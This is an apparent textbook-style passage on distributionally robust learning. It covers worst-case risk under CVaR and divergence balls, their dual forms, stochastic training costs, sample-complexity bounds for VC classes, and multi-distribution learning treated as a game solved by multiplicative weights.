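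Ordinary training selects C, while minimizing CVaR selects D at every level α below 95%. Training against a chi-square ball also selects D unless the radius is below about 0.00015. If the losses are monetary costs or squared measurement errors, choosing D really does trade a 0.01 increase in average loss for avoiding one large loss.

For classification, the meaning is less clear. The 0–1 loss is a step function whose gradient gives no direction for improvement, so learners train on a smoother surrogate loss. A common surrogate is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. If the losses of C and D are log losses, C gave the true label a probability of 90% on nine points and 14% on the tenth, while D gave it 74% on all ten. In a two-class problem, C makes one mistake and D makes none, so worst-case training selects the classifier with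 the lower 0–1 error.

An example from Holland has the opposite result. The learner must choose between two linear rules that always give opposite labels. Common inputs make up 90% of the data, and a distant outlier makes up the other 10%. Rule E is right on the common inputs and wrong on the outlier, and rule F is the reverse. If the outlier is twice as far out as the other inputs, the two rules have the following logistic losses (the log loss for a linear score).

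| | Loss on common inputs (90%) | Loss on the outlier (10%) | Average loss | 0–1 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.13 | 4.02 | 0.52 | 10% |
| F | 2.13 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 90% |

E's largest loss is 4.02 and F's is 2.13. Minimizing CVaR at any level below about 19% therefore selects F, which is wrong on nine cases in ten. E's largest loss is larger because the outlier it misclassifies lies far from the boundary, and the logistic loss on a mistake grows with that distance.

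Such conflicts require a limited hypothesis class. Hu and colleagues studied a learner that knows the training distribution exactly, can choose any rule, and uses a standard surrogate such as the logistic or cross-entropy loss. They proved that some solution of worst-case training then predicts the most probable label at every input, as ordinary training would. Holland proved that, under similar conditions, every minimiser of the tilted risk in a two-class problem has the smallest possible 0–1 error. The proof does not cover CVaR, which can have other minimisers because it ignores differences among small losses.

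Hu and colleagues proved a weaker result for finite data and a limited hypothesis class, when the model outputs a single real number. Any stationary point of worst-case training (where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. The adversary's weight on an example never decreases as the example's loss grows. Multiplying the slope of the original loss by this weight therefore gives the slope of a new loss that rises faster where the original is already high. For instance, the exponential loss is steeper than the logistic loss.

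Hu and colleagues conclude that worst-case training of classifiers does more harm than good, because a steeper loss is more sensitive to outliers and does not target worst-case 0–1 error. The theorem shows that a low worst-case surrogate loss is not by itself evidence that worst-case training has improved worst-case accuracy. It does not show that the two kinds of training learn the same classifier, since rules E and F can rank in either order, depending on the loss.

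### A threshold on the loss

The worst-case risk is a maximum over distributions, but it also equals a minimum over one number, a threshold η. This dual form shows which losses contribute to the risk and makes training easier.

For CVaR at level α, the adversary chooses weights r between 0 and 1/α that average 1, so as to maximise the average of r·ℓ, where ℓ is the loss. For any number η,

E[rℓ] = η + E[r(ℓ − η)] ≤ η + (1/α) E[(ℓ − η)₊],

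where (z)₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The equality holds because the weights average 1. The inequality holds because the adversary does best by putting the full weight 1/α on losses above η and no weight on losses below it. If exactly a share α of the losses lies above η, these weights average 1 and the two sides are equal. (When several losses equal η, the adversary gives them whatever weight remains.) Therefore

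CVaR = min over η of { η + (1/α) E[(ℓ − η)₊] }.

For hypothesis C and α = 10%, the threshold η = 0.1 gives 0.1 + 10 × (1.9/10) = 2.0, as in the table. For the 0–1 loss, η = 0 gives p/α and η = 1 gives 1. The smaller of the two is the map min(1, p/α).

For a Cressie–Read ball of order k > 1, the adversary's constraint is that the average of rᵏ be at most 1 + k(k − 1)ρ. The argument begins in the same way:

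E[rℓ] ≤ η + E[r(ℓ − η)₊].

Hölder's inequality bounds the average of a product by a product of moments. With k* = k/(k − 1), it gives

E[r(ℓ − η)₊] ≤ (E[rᵏ])^(1/k) · (E[(ℓ − η)₊^k*])^(1/k*).

Inserting the constraint and choosing the best η yields the formula of Duchi and Namkoong:

worst-case risk = min over η of { η + (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k) · (E[(ℓ − η)₊^k*])^(1/k*) }.

Hölder's inequality is an equality when r is proportional to (ℓ − η)₊ raised to the power 1/(k − 1). For chi-square (k = 2), the adversary therefore weights each example in proportion to the amount by which its loss exceeds the threshold η. As k grows, the power tends to zero, so all examples with losses above the threshold approach the same weight, as in CVaR.

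Duchi and Namkoong interpret the formula as controlling the tail of the loss distribution under P. The order k determines which moment of the tail matters, which is the second for k = 2, the 4/3 moment for k = 4 and the fifth for k = 1.25. A smaller order makes the risk more sensitive to the few largest losses. It also requires a higher moment to be finite, which it may not be if the losses have heavy tails.

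The threshold η sometimes excludes none of the losses. For hypothesis C and a chi-square ball of radius 0.5, the best η is −0.28, which is below all ten losses. In such cases, the chi-square risk equals the mean loss plus √(2ρ) times the standard deviation of the loss, which is 0.29 + 0.57 = 0.86 for C. A chi-square ball therefore penalises spread across the whole distribution when its radius is small, and ignores the smaller losses only when its radius is large enough.

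The Kullback–Leibler ball has no sharp threshold. Its dual form is

min over λ > 0 of { λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)] + λρ },

with weights proportional to exp(ℓ/λ). The number λ acts as a price on divergence, and a lower price lets the adversary concentrate more on large losses. This risk is finite only if the average of exp(ℓ/λ) is finite for some λ, a stronger condition than a finite moment.

### Solving for the adversary's weights

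On a sample, the adversary sees all the losses and then chooses one weight for each example, as *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) describes for the Cressie–Read family. The learner can then compute the gradient of the worst-case risk by holding these weights fixed and taking the weighted sum of the examples' gradients.

One training step on a batch of n examples then runs as follows:

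1. Compute the loss of each example under the current model.
2. Solve for the adversary's weights on the batch.
3. Average the examples' gradients using these weights.
4. Move the model's parameters a small step against the result.

*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) describes how to do the second step for CVaR and chi-square. For CVaR, the computer sorts the n losses and, starting with the largest, gives each a weight of 1/(αn). If αn is not a whole number, the last loss to receive any weight gets the remainder. With 25 examples and α = 10%, αn is 2.5, so the two largest losses receive 40% of the weight each and the third largest receives 20%.

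For a chi-square ball, each weight is proportional to (ℓ − η)₊, where only η is unknown. Bisection finds the η at which the average of (ℓ − η)₊² is 1 + 2ρ times the square of the average of (ℓ − η)₊. On hypothesis C's ten losses with ρ = 0.5, the loss of 2.0 receives 40% of the total weight and the other nine receive 6.7% each. The Kullback–Leibler ball would give that loss 49.5%, and CVaR at level 10% would give it all the weight.

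This work takes much less computation than the gradients of a large model. The harder problem is that the adversary is weaker on a batch than on the full data. With a batch of one, the only possible weight is 1, and the method is ordinary training. Suppose a hypothesis has an error of 1% under the 0–1 loss, so its CVaR at level 1% is 100%. A batch of ten contains an error about 10% of the time, so the average CVaR over such batches is about 10%.

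Levy and colleagues bound this bias. For CVaR, it shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(αn), so protecting smaller subpopulations requires larger batches. It shrinks faster, as 1/(λn), if a penalty of λ times the chi-square divergence replaces the fixed radius.

### The cost of stochastic training

The simplest way to avoid the bias is to use all N training examples at every step, but this takes a lot of computation. Another way is to treat the threshold η as a parameter and minimise the dual form over η and the model together. The dual form of CVaR is an ordinary average, so a single random example gives an unbiased gradient. However, only examples with losses above η change the model, and their gradients are multiplied by 1/α, so the updates become rare, large and noisy.

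Levy and colleagues use fewer examples per step with a multilevel estimator, which takes the gradient on a small batch and adds a random correction for its bias. To compute the correction, the estimator draws a larger batch, usually twice as large but occasionally much larger. It subtracts the average of the gradients on the two halves from the gradient on the whole, then divides the difference by the probability of drawing a batch of that size. With a starting batch of 10, the corrected gradient can match, on average, the gradient on a batch of 10,240 while using about 110 examples per step.

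For a chi-square ball with a fixed radius, the noise in this estimator can be too large. Levy and colleagues therefore replace the radius with a penalty λ and optimise λ along with the model. They split the range of λ into intervals, each with an upper end twice its lower end, train on each interval in turn and keep the best result.

The next table gives the number of gradient computations each method needs, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Here ε is the excess worst-case risk allowed on the training data. The bounds assume that the loss is convex in the model's parameters and does not change too steeply.

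| Method | CVaR at level α | Chi-square ball, radius ρ | Chi-square penalty λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All N examples at each step | N/ε² | N/ε² | N/ε² |
| Single examples, dual form | 1/(α²ε²) | no comparable bound | 1/(λ²ε²) |
| Levy and colleagues | 1/(αε²) | ρ/ε³ | 1/(λε²) |
| Lower bound for any such method | 1/(αε²) | ρ/ε² | 1/(λε²) |

Ordinary training needs about 1/ε² gradients, or 10,000 when ε = 0.01. At the same ε, with α = 5% and a million training examples, CVaR needs about 200,000 with the multilevel estimator, four million with the single-example method and ten billion with full batches. The multilevel method is optimal for CVaR and the chi-square penalty. For the chi-square ball, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 1/ε, and Levy and colleagues left open whether this gap could be removed.

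Their experiments used linear classifiers trained on neural-network features of digit images and ImageNet photographs. Plain batches worked better than the multilevel estimator, whose gradients were noisier. Batches of 50 to 5,000 needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than full batches. For the chi-square penalty on ImageNet, training to within 2% of the best objective took 16.5 minutes with batches of 5,000 and 380 minutes with full batches. Batches of 10 were sometimes too small. With the same penalty on the digits, they never came within 2% of the best objective.

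*Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) addresses the same bias for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It introduces a gradient estimator based on an approximation to the term λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)], with a parameter that trades accuracy against ease of optimisation. With batches of 1,000, it performed about as well as the estimator of Levy and colleagues. The bias is already small at that size, so the new estimator could help more with small batches.

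Levy and colleagues' experimental results also fit the theory of the 0–1 loss. Their digit data combined 60,000 handwritten images with 600 typed ones. Compared with ordinary training, worst-case training lowered the log loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27%, but raised accuracy there only slightly. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy on the ten worst classes by about four percentage points and lowered average accuracy by about one.

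## How many examples does protection against reweighting cost?

Under the 0–1 loss, ordinary training finds the hypothesis with the smallest worst-case error on the sample, so protection against reweighting requires more data but no new algorithm. More data is needed because a small uncertainty in the ordinary error p can become a much larger uncertainty in the worst-case error. For a chi-square ball of radius 1 and a tolerated worst-case error of 5%, protection raises the number of examples needed per unit of VC dimension from about 20 to about 400, even if some hypothesis in the class has zero error.

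An uncertainty set in the Cressie–Read family grows if the user raises the radius ρ or lowers the order k. Raising ρ multiplies the number of examples by some factor. Lowering k can do more damage, because it can change the power of 1/ε in the number of examples. The power depends on

k* = k/(k − 1),

which is 4/3 for k = 4, 2 for chi-square, 3 for k = 1.5 and 5 for k = 1.25, and grows without limit as k approaches 1. In the dual form of the worst-case risk, k* was the moment of the largest losses that the risk depends on.

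### The rate for bounded losses

Duchi and Namkoong studied a learner who minimises the worst-case risk on a sample of n examples, when every loss lies between 0 and some maximum M. For fixed k and ρ, the learner's excess worst-case risk falls as

n^(−1/max(2, k*)),

up to a logarithmic factor, and no other learner can achieve a better exponent. For k of 2 or more this is the familiar 1/√n, so halving the excess takes four times as many examples. Below 2 the rate is slower. Halving the excess takes eight times as many examples at k = 1.5 and 32 times as many at k = 1.25.

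The slowdown comes from the high moment. A fifth moment, for example, depends mostly on the few largest losses, and a sample may contain none of them.

The upper bound has explicit but large constants. For a chi-square ball of radius 1 and losses between 0 and 1, the 95% confidence bound on the error in estimating one hypothesis's worst-case risk stays above 1 until n reaches about 170,000, so it is uninformative for smaller samples. The theorem is more useful for describing how the error scales.

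Duchi and Namkoong extend the bound from one hypothesis to a whole class by using a finite cover, which is a list of hypotheses such that every member of the class has nearly the same loss as some hypothesis on the list at every possible data point. Such a list exists when the loss changes smoothly with a bounded set of parameters. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, point out that no such list exists for the 0–1 loss even in very simple classes. One example is the class of rules that output 1 inside an interval on the line and 0 outside it. Any two different intervals disagree at some point, where their losses differ by 1, so no finite list comes close to all of them. Yet this class has a VC dimension of only 2 and is easy to learn, so a theorem for VC classes needed a different argument.

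### Two coins that a sample cannot tell apart

The lower bound uses random losses that take only the values 0 and M. When M = 1, the loss is always 0 under one distribution and is 1 with probability 1/(4n) under the other. A sample of n examples from the second distribution contains no 1s with probability (1 − 1/(4n))ⁿ, or about 78%, and is then identical to a sample from the first. Any estimate the learner gives after seeing only zeros is therefore wrong, for at least one of the two distributions, by at least half the difference between their worst-case risks.

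For the standard risk this hardly matters, since the two risks differ by only 1/(4n). The worst-case risk of the first distribution is 0, but that of the second is close to

(k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k) · (1/(4n))^(1/k*).

With n = 10,000 and ρ = 1, a loss of 1 has probability 0.0025%. The worst-case risk is then about 0.07% at k = 4, 0.71% at k = 2 and 2.5% at k = 1.5. A learner that sees 10,000 losses of 0 cannot rule out a risk this large.

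When k is above 2, this difference shrinks faster than 1/√n, and a different pair of coins gives the stronger bound. Duchi and Namkoong set one coin's probability just above the saturation threshold, where the worst-case risk reaches its maximum, and the other's just below it. For chi-square with ρ = 1, the threshold is 1/3. With n = 10,000, the two probabilities can be about 33.5% and 33.2%. The frequency observed in a sample typically fluctuates by about 0.5 percentage points, so the learner cannot reliably tell the coins apart, but their worst-case risks are 100% and 99.75%. The difference between these risks shrinks as 1/√n, as it would for the standard risk. The larger of the differences from the two pairs sets the rate, so the exponent contains max(2, k*).

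These examples concern estimating a risk, but a learner might choose the right hypothesis without knowing its risk. Duchi and Namkoong rule this out using the loss θx, where x is the data point and the learner chooses θ between −M and M. They construct pairs of distributions that a sample cannot distinguish and for which no θ is close to optimal on both, which gives the same rates. The argument also extends beyond the Cressie–Read family. If f(t) grows no faster than tᵏ for large t, the excess risk cannot fall faster than n^(−1/k*).

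### Why the usual rate can return

In the rare-loss example, the distribution changes with n. The loss of 1 has probability 1/(4n), so at every n the sample usually contains no such loss. A minimax rate allows this because it describes the hardest distribution at each sample size. If the distribution stays fixed while n grows, the rare losses eventually appear in large numbers.

Suppose the loss is 1 with probability 0.1%, with k = 1.5 and ρ = 1. The worst-case risk is then 9.2%. A sample of 100,000 contains about 100 such losses, give or take 10, so it determines the worst-case risk to within about 0.3 percentage points. Quadrupling the sample size roughly halves this uncertainty, even though k is below 2.

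Duchi and Namkoong prove a general version of this for learned parameters. Under regularity conditions, the distance between the learned and best parameters shrinks as 1/√n for every order k > 1, and the errors approach a normal distribution, so the user can compute confidence intervals. The conditions include a unique best set of parameters, a loss that is differentiable in the parameters and has finite moments of order 2k*, and a dual objective that curves upwards in every direction around its minimum.

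The result is asymptotic and does not give a sample size beyond which it holds. A user who has seen only zeros cannot tell whether the remaining risk is negligible or the sample is still too small. The slower rate is the relevant one for a guarantee that holds at a given n without knowledge of the distribution.

### Classes of finite VC dimension

In August 2026, Aigner-Horev and colleagues determined the cost for the 0–1 loss, for any class of finite VC dimension d and every order k > 1. The number of examples is d + log(1/δ) times the following factor:

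- realizable, for a worst-case error of at most ε: max(1/ε, ρ^(1/(k−1)) / ε^k*)
- agnostic, for an excess worst-case error of at most ε: max(1/ε², ρ^(1/(k−1)) / ε^max(k*, 2))

The upper and lower bounds match up to constants that depend on k, and also up to logarithmic factors in the agnostic case. The lower bounds hold when ε is small and the class has at least three hypotheses.

The realizable bound has a short derivation. Let p₀ be the ordinary error at which the worst-case error equals ε.

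The first step is to reduce the problem to ordinary learning. Worst-case error increases strictly with ordinary error until it saturates, so a hypothesis has worst-case error at most ε exactly when its ordinary error is at most p₀. The classical theorem for realizable learning therefore bounds the number of examples needed, above and below, by universal constant multiples of (d + log(1/δ))/p₀.

**Step 2. Approximating the map.** Let u = q/p be the adversary's weight on the error region. Cases outside that region contribute a nonnegative amount to the divergence, so fₖ(u) ≤ ρ/p. Since fₖ(u) grows like uᵏ, u is at most a constant times 1 + (ρ/p)^(1/k).

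For a bound in the other direction, note that below saturation the adversary uses the whole radius, which means that

p·uᵏ + (1 − p)·vᵏ = 1 + k(k − 1)ρ.

Because v is at most 1, it follows that p·uᵏ ≥ p + k(k − 1)ρ, and so u is at least (1 + k(k − 1)ρ/p)^(1/k). The two bounds on u agree up to constants that depend on k. Multiplying by p gives

q ≈ p + ρ^(1/k) · p^(1/k*).

**Step 3: solve for p₀.** Set q = ε. If the first term dominates, p₀ is about ε. If the second dominates, p₀^(1/k*) is about ε/ρ^(1/k), and raising both sides to the power k* gives

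p₀ ≈ ε^k* / ρ^(1/(k−1)).

We use the smaller of the two values because both terms must stay below ε. The reciprocal of that value is the factor in the theorem.

The upper bound in step 1 relies on Hanneke's majority vote. Empirical risk minimisation also works, but its guarantee has an additional factor of about log(1/p₀) on the term in d. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that every proper learner needs this factor for some classes.

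The next table gives the number of examples needed per unit of d for ε = 5% and ρ = 1. The columns labelled "rate" leave out all constants. The values in the 1/p₀ column come from solving the exact map from the earlier section, so they include the constants that depend on k.

| Order k | k* | Realizable, rate | Realizable, 1/p₀ | Agnostic, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift allowed | – | 20 | 20 | 400 |
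| 4 | 4/3 | 54 | 125 | 400 |
| 2 (chi-square) | 2 | 400 | 840 | 400 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 8,000 | 5,400 | 8,000 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 3.2 million | 63,000 | 3.2 million |

The rate approximates the sample size well for k = 1.5 and above, but at k = 1.25 it overstates the number of examples needed in the realizable case by a factor of about fifty. The constants change quickly as k approaches 1, and Aigner-Horev and colleagues note that their analysis is not uniform there. The rate still describes how the sample size grows as the tolerance ε shrinks. When ε is small, halving it multiplies the number of examples needed in the realizable case by about 2^k*, which is 4 for chi-square and 32 for k = 1.25.

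The effect of the radius is easier to see if the realizable factor is written as

(1/ε) · (1 + (ρ/ε)^(1/(k−1))).

Protection requires relatively few extra examples as long as ρ is no larger than about ε. This range includes the chi-square radius of 0.026, the smallest that could explain an error rising from 5% to 10% on a rebuilt test set. For a worst-case error of 5% at that radius, 1/p₀ is about 53, compared with 20 without protection. Once ρ is well above ε, doubling the radius raises 1/p₀ by about 26% at k = 4, doubles it at k = 2 and quadruples it at k = 1.5. Keeping the radius small therefore helps more when users want a low order k.

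### Which errors decide the agnostic rate

When no hypothesis is perfect, the learner has to compare hypotheses whose ordinary errors can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Two quantities change with the error level p.

The sampling noise is larger for common errors. Across the whole class, the error measured on the sample differs from the true error by about √(p·d/n), as long as p is above d/n. Below that level the difference is about d/n. (Both statements ignore logarithmic factors.)

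The slope of the map, by contrast, is larger for rare errors. It is about 1 + (ρ/p)^(1/k).

Multiplying noise by slope gives the uncertainty in the worst-case error. The part of it that comes from reweighting is

√(p·d/n) · (ρ/p)^(1/k) = ρ^(1/k) · √(d/n) · p^(1/2 − 1/k).

The exponent of p is negative for k below 2, zero at k = 2 and positive for k above 2. The table below gives the value of this expression, in percentage points, for ρ = 1 and n = 10,000d.

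| Ordinary error p | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Hypotheses with the rarest errors are the hardest to assess at k = 1.5, while those with common errors are the hardest at k = 4. For chi-square, the steeper slope at small p exactly cancels the smaller noise.

The agnostic bound follows by taking p at the two ends of its range. At the lower end, p = d/n, the uncertainty is about ρ^(1/k) · (d/n)^(1/k*). Setting this equal to ε gives n = d·ρ^(1/(k−1))/ε^k*, the same as in the realizable case. The upper end is the saturation threshold, which is roughly 1/(1 + ρ^(1/(k−1))). There the total uncertainty is about the square root of (1 + ρ^(1/(k−1)))·d/n, which leads to

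n = d · (1 + ρ^(1/(k−1))) / ε².

The learner needs the larger of these two numbers. When k is below 2, k* exceeds 2, so the number from rare errors is larger for small ε.

Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove that both requirements are necessary. An agnostic learner must also succeed when a perfect hypothesis exists, so the realizable lower bound applies. To prove the other requirement, they spread a total probability equal to the saturation threshold over d − 1 inputs that the class can label in every possible way. At each input, one label is only slightly more common than the other. With too few examples per input, the learner picks the less common label at a substantial share of the inputs, and these mistakes become excess worst-case error under the map.

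For chi-square with a radius around 1, protection increases the number of examples an agnostic learner needs by only a constant factor, since the bound is (1 + ρ)/ε² instead of 1/ε². A realizable learner needs about ρ/ε times as many examples, or 20 times as many in the example. Ordinary learning needs far fewer examples when the class contains a perfect hypothesis, but chi-square protection removes most of that advantage. For k = 1.5 and ε = 5%, the agnostic sample size stays at the ordinary rate until the radius exceeds about √ε, or 0.22.

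In the agnostic setting, however, this small number of examples only brings the learner's worst-case error close to that of the best hypothesis in the class, which can still be large. If the best hypothesis has an ordinary error of 10%, its worst-case error over the chi-square ball of radius 1 is 52%, and the usual number of examples brings the learner to within about 5 points of that.

### The cost of a cap on the weights

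For CVaR at level α and convex losses, the method of Levy and colleagues needs 1/(αε²) gradient computations. If each computation uses a new example, the method also needs 1/(αε²) examples.

Their lower bound for CVaR shows that no algorithm can succeed with fewer examples. It holds even if each example reveals the entire loss function, rather than just the loss and gradient at one setting of the parameters, and even if the model has a single parameter. The proof again compares two coins, this time with probabilities close to α.

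The factor 1/α arises because only about αn of n examples belong to the worst share α, and an average over αn values has an error of about 1/√(αn). Reducing this error to ε = 5% when α = 5% takes about 8,000 examples, compared with 400 for the standard risk.

The noise-and-slope argument gives the same factor for VC classes. Under a cap, the map has slope 1/α until p reaches α, where it saturates. The noise up to that point is at most √(αd/n), so the uncertainty in the worst-case error is at most √(d/(αn)), and the agnostic case requires about d/(αε²) examples. In the realizable case p₀ = αε, so the requirement is d/(αε). A cap therefore multiplies the sample size by 1/α in both cases and leaves the power of 1/ε unchanged, whereas a divergence ball of finite order always raises that power in the realizable case.

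### How the earlier bounds fell short

Zhou and Liu had already studied VC classes in 2023, for the chi-square ball only. Aigner-Horev and colleagues compare those bounds with their own:

| Chi-square ball, fixed radius | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, 2023 | d/ε | d/ε² |
| Upper bound, 2023 | d/ε² | d/ε⁴ |
| Both bounds, 2026 | d/ε² | d/ε² |

At ε = 5%, the 2023 bounds implied that agnostic learning needs between 400 and 160,000 examples per unit of d. The number needed turned out to be at the lower end of that range. The realizable case has its own range, and there the number turned out to be at the upper end.

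The power ε⁴ comes from treating the map as a square root at every error level. Near zero, a square-root map can turn a difference of Δ in ordinary error into a difference of √Δ. When errors are common, the sampling noise Δ can be as large as √(d/n). Combining the two gives (d/n)^(1/4), and hence d/ε⁴. This is an overestimate because no hypothesis is subject to both effects at once. The noise is only about d/n where the map is steepest, and it reaches √(d/n) only where the map is nearly straight. Keeping track of p throughout the proof avoids the overestimate.

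Zhou and Liu extended their approach in 2026 to bounded real-valued losses and all orders k > 1. They measure the richness of a class by its Rademacher complexity, which is how well its losses can correlate with random signs. Their bound on excess risk falls as n^(−1/(2k*)), so an excess risk of ε requires on the order of 1/ε^(2k*) examples. This is 1/ε⁴ again for chi-square. At k = 1.5 and ε = 5% it is 64 million, compared with 8,000 from the rate of Duchi and Namkoong. Zhou and Liu apply their bound to linear classifiers with a hinge loss, Gaussian kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, but these all have finite covers, so the faster rate of Duchi and Namkoong applies too. The slower bound could still be useful for real-valued classes with no finite cover, where neither the faster rate nor the 2026 theorem for the 0–1 loss applies.

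These bounds for real-valued losses also become very loose at small radii. Both contain the factor c/(c − 1), where c = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k). For chi-square, this factor is about 1,000 at ρ = 0.001 and grows without limit as ρ falls to zero, although shrinking the uncertainty set cannot make the problem itself so much harder than ordinary learning. The factor appears because the proofs control the sampling error for every possible value of the threshold η in the dual form at once, and the range of possible values becomes very wide when ρ is small. Aigner-Horev and colleagues work directly with the map and never introduce η, so their bounds return to the classical ones as ρ tends to zero.

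### Kullback–Leibler balls

The formulas break down at k = 1, where k* is infinite. The divergence there is defined by t log t, which grows more slowly than tᵏ for every k > 1. Duchi and Namkoong's lower bound for general divergences therefore indicates that the excess risk can fall no faster than n^(−1/k*) for any such k. Since k* grows without limit as k approaches 1, the number of examples must grow faster than any power of 1/ε.

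Aigner-Horev and colleagues expect something similar, based on how the map affects rare errors. They leave the exact sample complexity open, and no later paper appears to have settled it as of December 2026.

Part of the answer nevertheless follows from step 1 of the realizable derivation, which does not depend on k. The cost is (d + log(1/δ))/p₀, where p₀ now solves

ε log(ε/p₀) + (1 − ε) log((1 − ε)/(1 − p₀)) = ρ.

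Since p₀ is smaller than ε, the second term is negative. The first term must therefore exceed ρ, which gives

1/p₀ > exp(ρ/ε)/ε.

The number of examples needed in the realizable case is therefore exponential in ρ/ε. For ε = 5% and ρ = 1, the exact equation gives about 26 billion examples per unit of d. Lowering ε to 4% raises this to 4.8 trillion.

The agnostic case uses the concavity of the map from ordinary error to worst-case error, which Duchi and Namkoong note for f-divergences in general. Because the map is concave and starts at zero, it is steepest there, so two hypotheses whose ordinary errors differ by at most p₀ have worst-case errors that differ by at most ε. Ordinary agnostic learning with tolerance p₀ is therefore enough, and it takes about d/p₀² examples. The realizable lower bound still applies, so the number of examples needed per unit of d is between 1/p₀ and 1/p₀², and is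 exponential in ρ/ε either way.

Because the exponent is ρ/ε, protecting against a Kullback–Leibler ball takes a manageable number of examples when the radius ρ is about as small as the tolerated error ε. With both equal to 0.05, the realizable case takes about 120 examples per unit of d.

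## What if the test distribution is one of a known list?

If the test distribution is one of K sources that the learner can sample, the data needed for a single good predictor grows with d + K instead of d × K. For 50 hospitals, a class with d = 100 and an excess worst-case error of at most 5%, that means about 60,000 examples instead of two million, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. To get this saving, the learner must be able to choose which source to sample next as results come in, and the user must accept a predictor that makes some choices at random.

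### Sampling on demand

In multi-distribution learning, the learner faces K unknown distributions D₁, …, D_K. At each step it picks one of them and receives a random labelled example. The pick may depend on all earlier examples, and the cost is the total number of examples from all K sources. The output must satisfy

max over i of err(h, Dᵢ) ≤ R* + ε,

where R* is again the smallest worst-case error in the class. If the predictor is randomised, err is its expected error.

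Like any bound over a finite list, this guarantee covers every mixture of the K distributions, so a user who expects patients from all 50 hospitals doesn't need to know the proportions. The guarantee does not cover a 51st hospital unless its cases resemble some mixture of the others. The hypothesis is also not guaranteed to be the best one for each mixture. If all test cases come from D₁, another hypothesis might do much better.

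The obvious method is to draw about d/ε² examples from each of the K distributions, for a total of about dK/ε², and choose the hypothesis whose largest sample error is smallest. In the realizable setting, the learner could instead pool the distributions in equal shares and train until the average error is below ε/K. The error on every distribution is then below ε, but reaching such a small average takes about dK/ε examples.

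A factor of K is unavoidable if the data is collected in advance, as Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023) note in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*. One distribution may be much harder to learn than the rest, and a learner that does not know which one has to sample each as if it were the hard one. A learner that samples on demand can first find the hard distributions and then draw most of its examples from them.

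### When one hypothesis is right everywhere

Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017) introduced the problem in *Collaborative PAC Learning*, for the case where some hypothesis in the class makes no errors on any of the K distributions. Their method starts from the fact that a hypothesis with average error at most ε/4 over the K distributions has error at most ε/2 on at least half of them. Otherwise the average would exceed ε/4.

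If each distribution may have its own hypothesis, the learner can repeat three steps:

1. Draw about d/ε examples from an equal mixture of the remaining distributions, and fit a hypothesis to them.
2. Test it on about 1/ε new examples from each remaining distribution.
3. Assign it to the distributions where it passes, and remove them from the list.

Each round removes at least half of the list, so 50 distributions take at most six rounds. The total is about (d + K)/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors.

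A single predictor for all K distributions is harder to build, because a hypothesis from a late round may do badly on distributions that the learner has already removed. Blum and colleagues therefore keep sampling from every distribution and group the distributions by how many earlier hypotheses failed on them. Each new hypothesis must do well on most members of every group. After a number of rounds proportional to log K, for each distribution, at least 60% of the hypotheses have error at most ε/6, and the learner outputs the majority vote of all the hypotheses.

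The vote has error at most ε. When it is wrong, at least half of all the hypotheses are wrong. At most 40% of the hypotheses are bad, so good hypotheses that are wrong make up at least 10% of the total, which is at least a sixth of the good ones. Each good hypothesis errs on at most ε/6 of cases, so a sixth or more of them can be wrong together on at most six times that share, which is ε.

The method of Blum and colleagues used up to log²K times as many examples as learning on one distribution. Two 2018 papers, *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* by Chen, Zhang and Zhou, and *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning*, reduced this factor to log K.

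The halving argument fails when R* is above zero. A hypothesis can then have an average error below R* but an error far above R* on some distributions, if it does unusually well on the others. The learner has to trade off its errors on the different distributions, and researchers treat this as a game.

### A game between a learner and an adversary

The adversary chooses weights w₁, …, w_K that add up to 1, and these define a mixture of the distributions. The learner then chooses the hypothesis with the smallest error on that mixture. After each round, the adversary raises the weight of the distributions where this hypothesis did badly:

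new wᵢ is proportional to old wᵢ × exp(η · err(h, Dᵢ)),

where η is a step size. This rule goes by the names Hedge and multiplicative weights.

For example, suppose K = 2 and the class contains only two hypotheses, G and H. G errs on 10% of D₁ and 40% of D₂, while H errs on 30% of D₁ and 10% of D₂. H is the better single choice, so R* is its larger error, 30%. The table shows the game with η = 5, assuming both players know the errors exactly.

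| Round | Weight of D₁ | Weight of D₂ | Error of G on the mixture | Error of H on the mixture | Learner picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25.0% | 20.0% | H |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 18.1% | 24.6% | G |
| 3 | 38% | 62% | 28.7% | 17.6% | H |
| 4 | 62% | 38% | 21.3% | 22.4% | G |
| 5 | 27% | 73% | 31.9% | 15.4% | H |

In round 1, H has the lower error on the equal mixture. It errs on 30% of D₁ and 10% of D₂, so the two weights grow by factors of exp(1.5) = 4.48 and exp(0.5) = 1.65. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become 73% and 27%. D₁ now dominates the mixture, so the learner switches to G. G does badly on D₂, so D₂'s weight rises to 62% for round 3. After round 5 the weights are back at 50% each and the cycle repeats.

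The learner picked H in three rounds out of five and G in two. A predictor that uses H with probability 60% and G with probability 40% has an expected error of 22% on each distribution, which is lower than R*. No other combination of G and H has a lower worst-case error, because if the adversary puts 60% of the weight on D₁ and 40% on D₂, both hypotheses err on 22% of the mixture, and so does any random choice between them. These strategies form an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own.

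The adversary's weights average 50% and 50% over the five rounds, which is not yet the equilibrium of 60% and 40%. A step size of 5 makes the weights swing widely. With smaller steps and more rounds, their average approaches the equilibrium.

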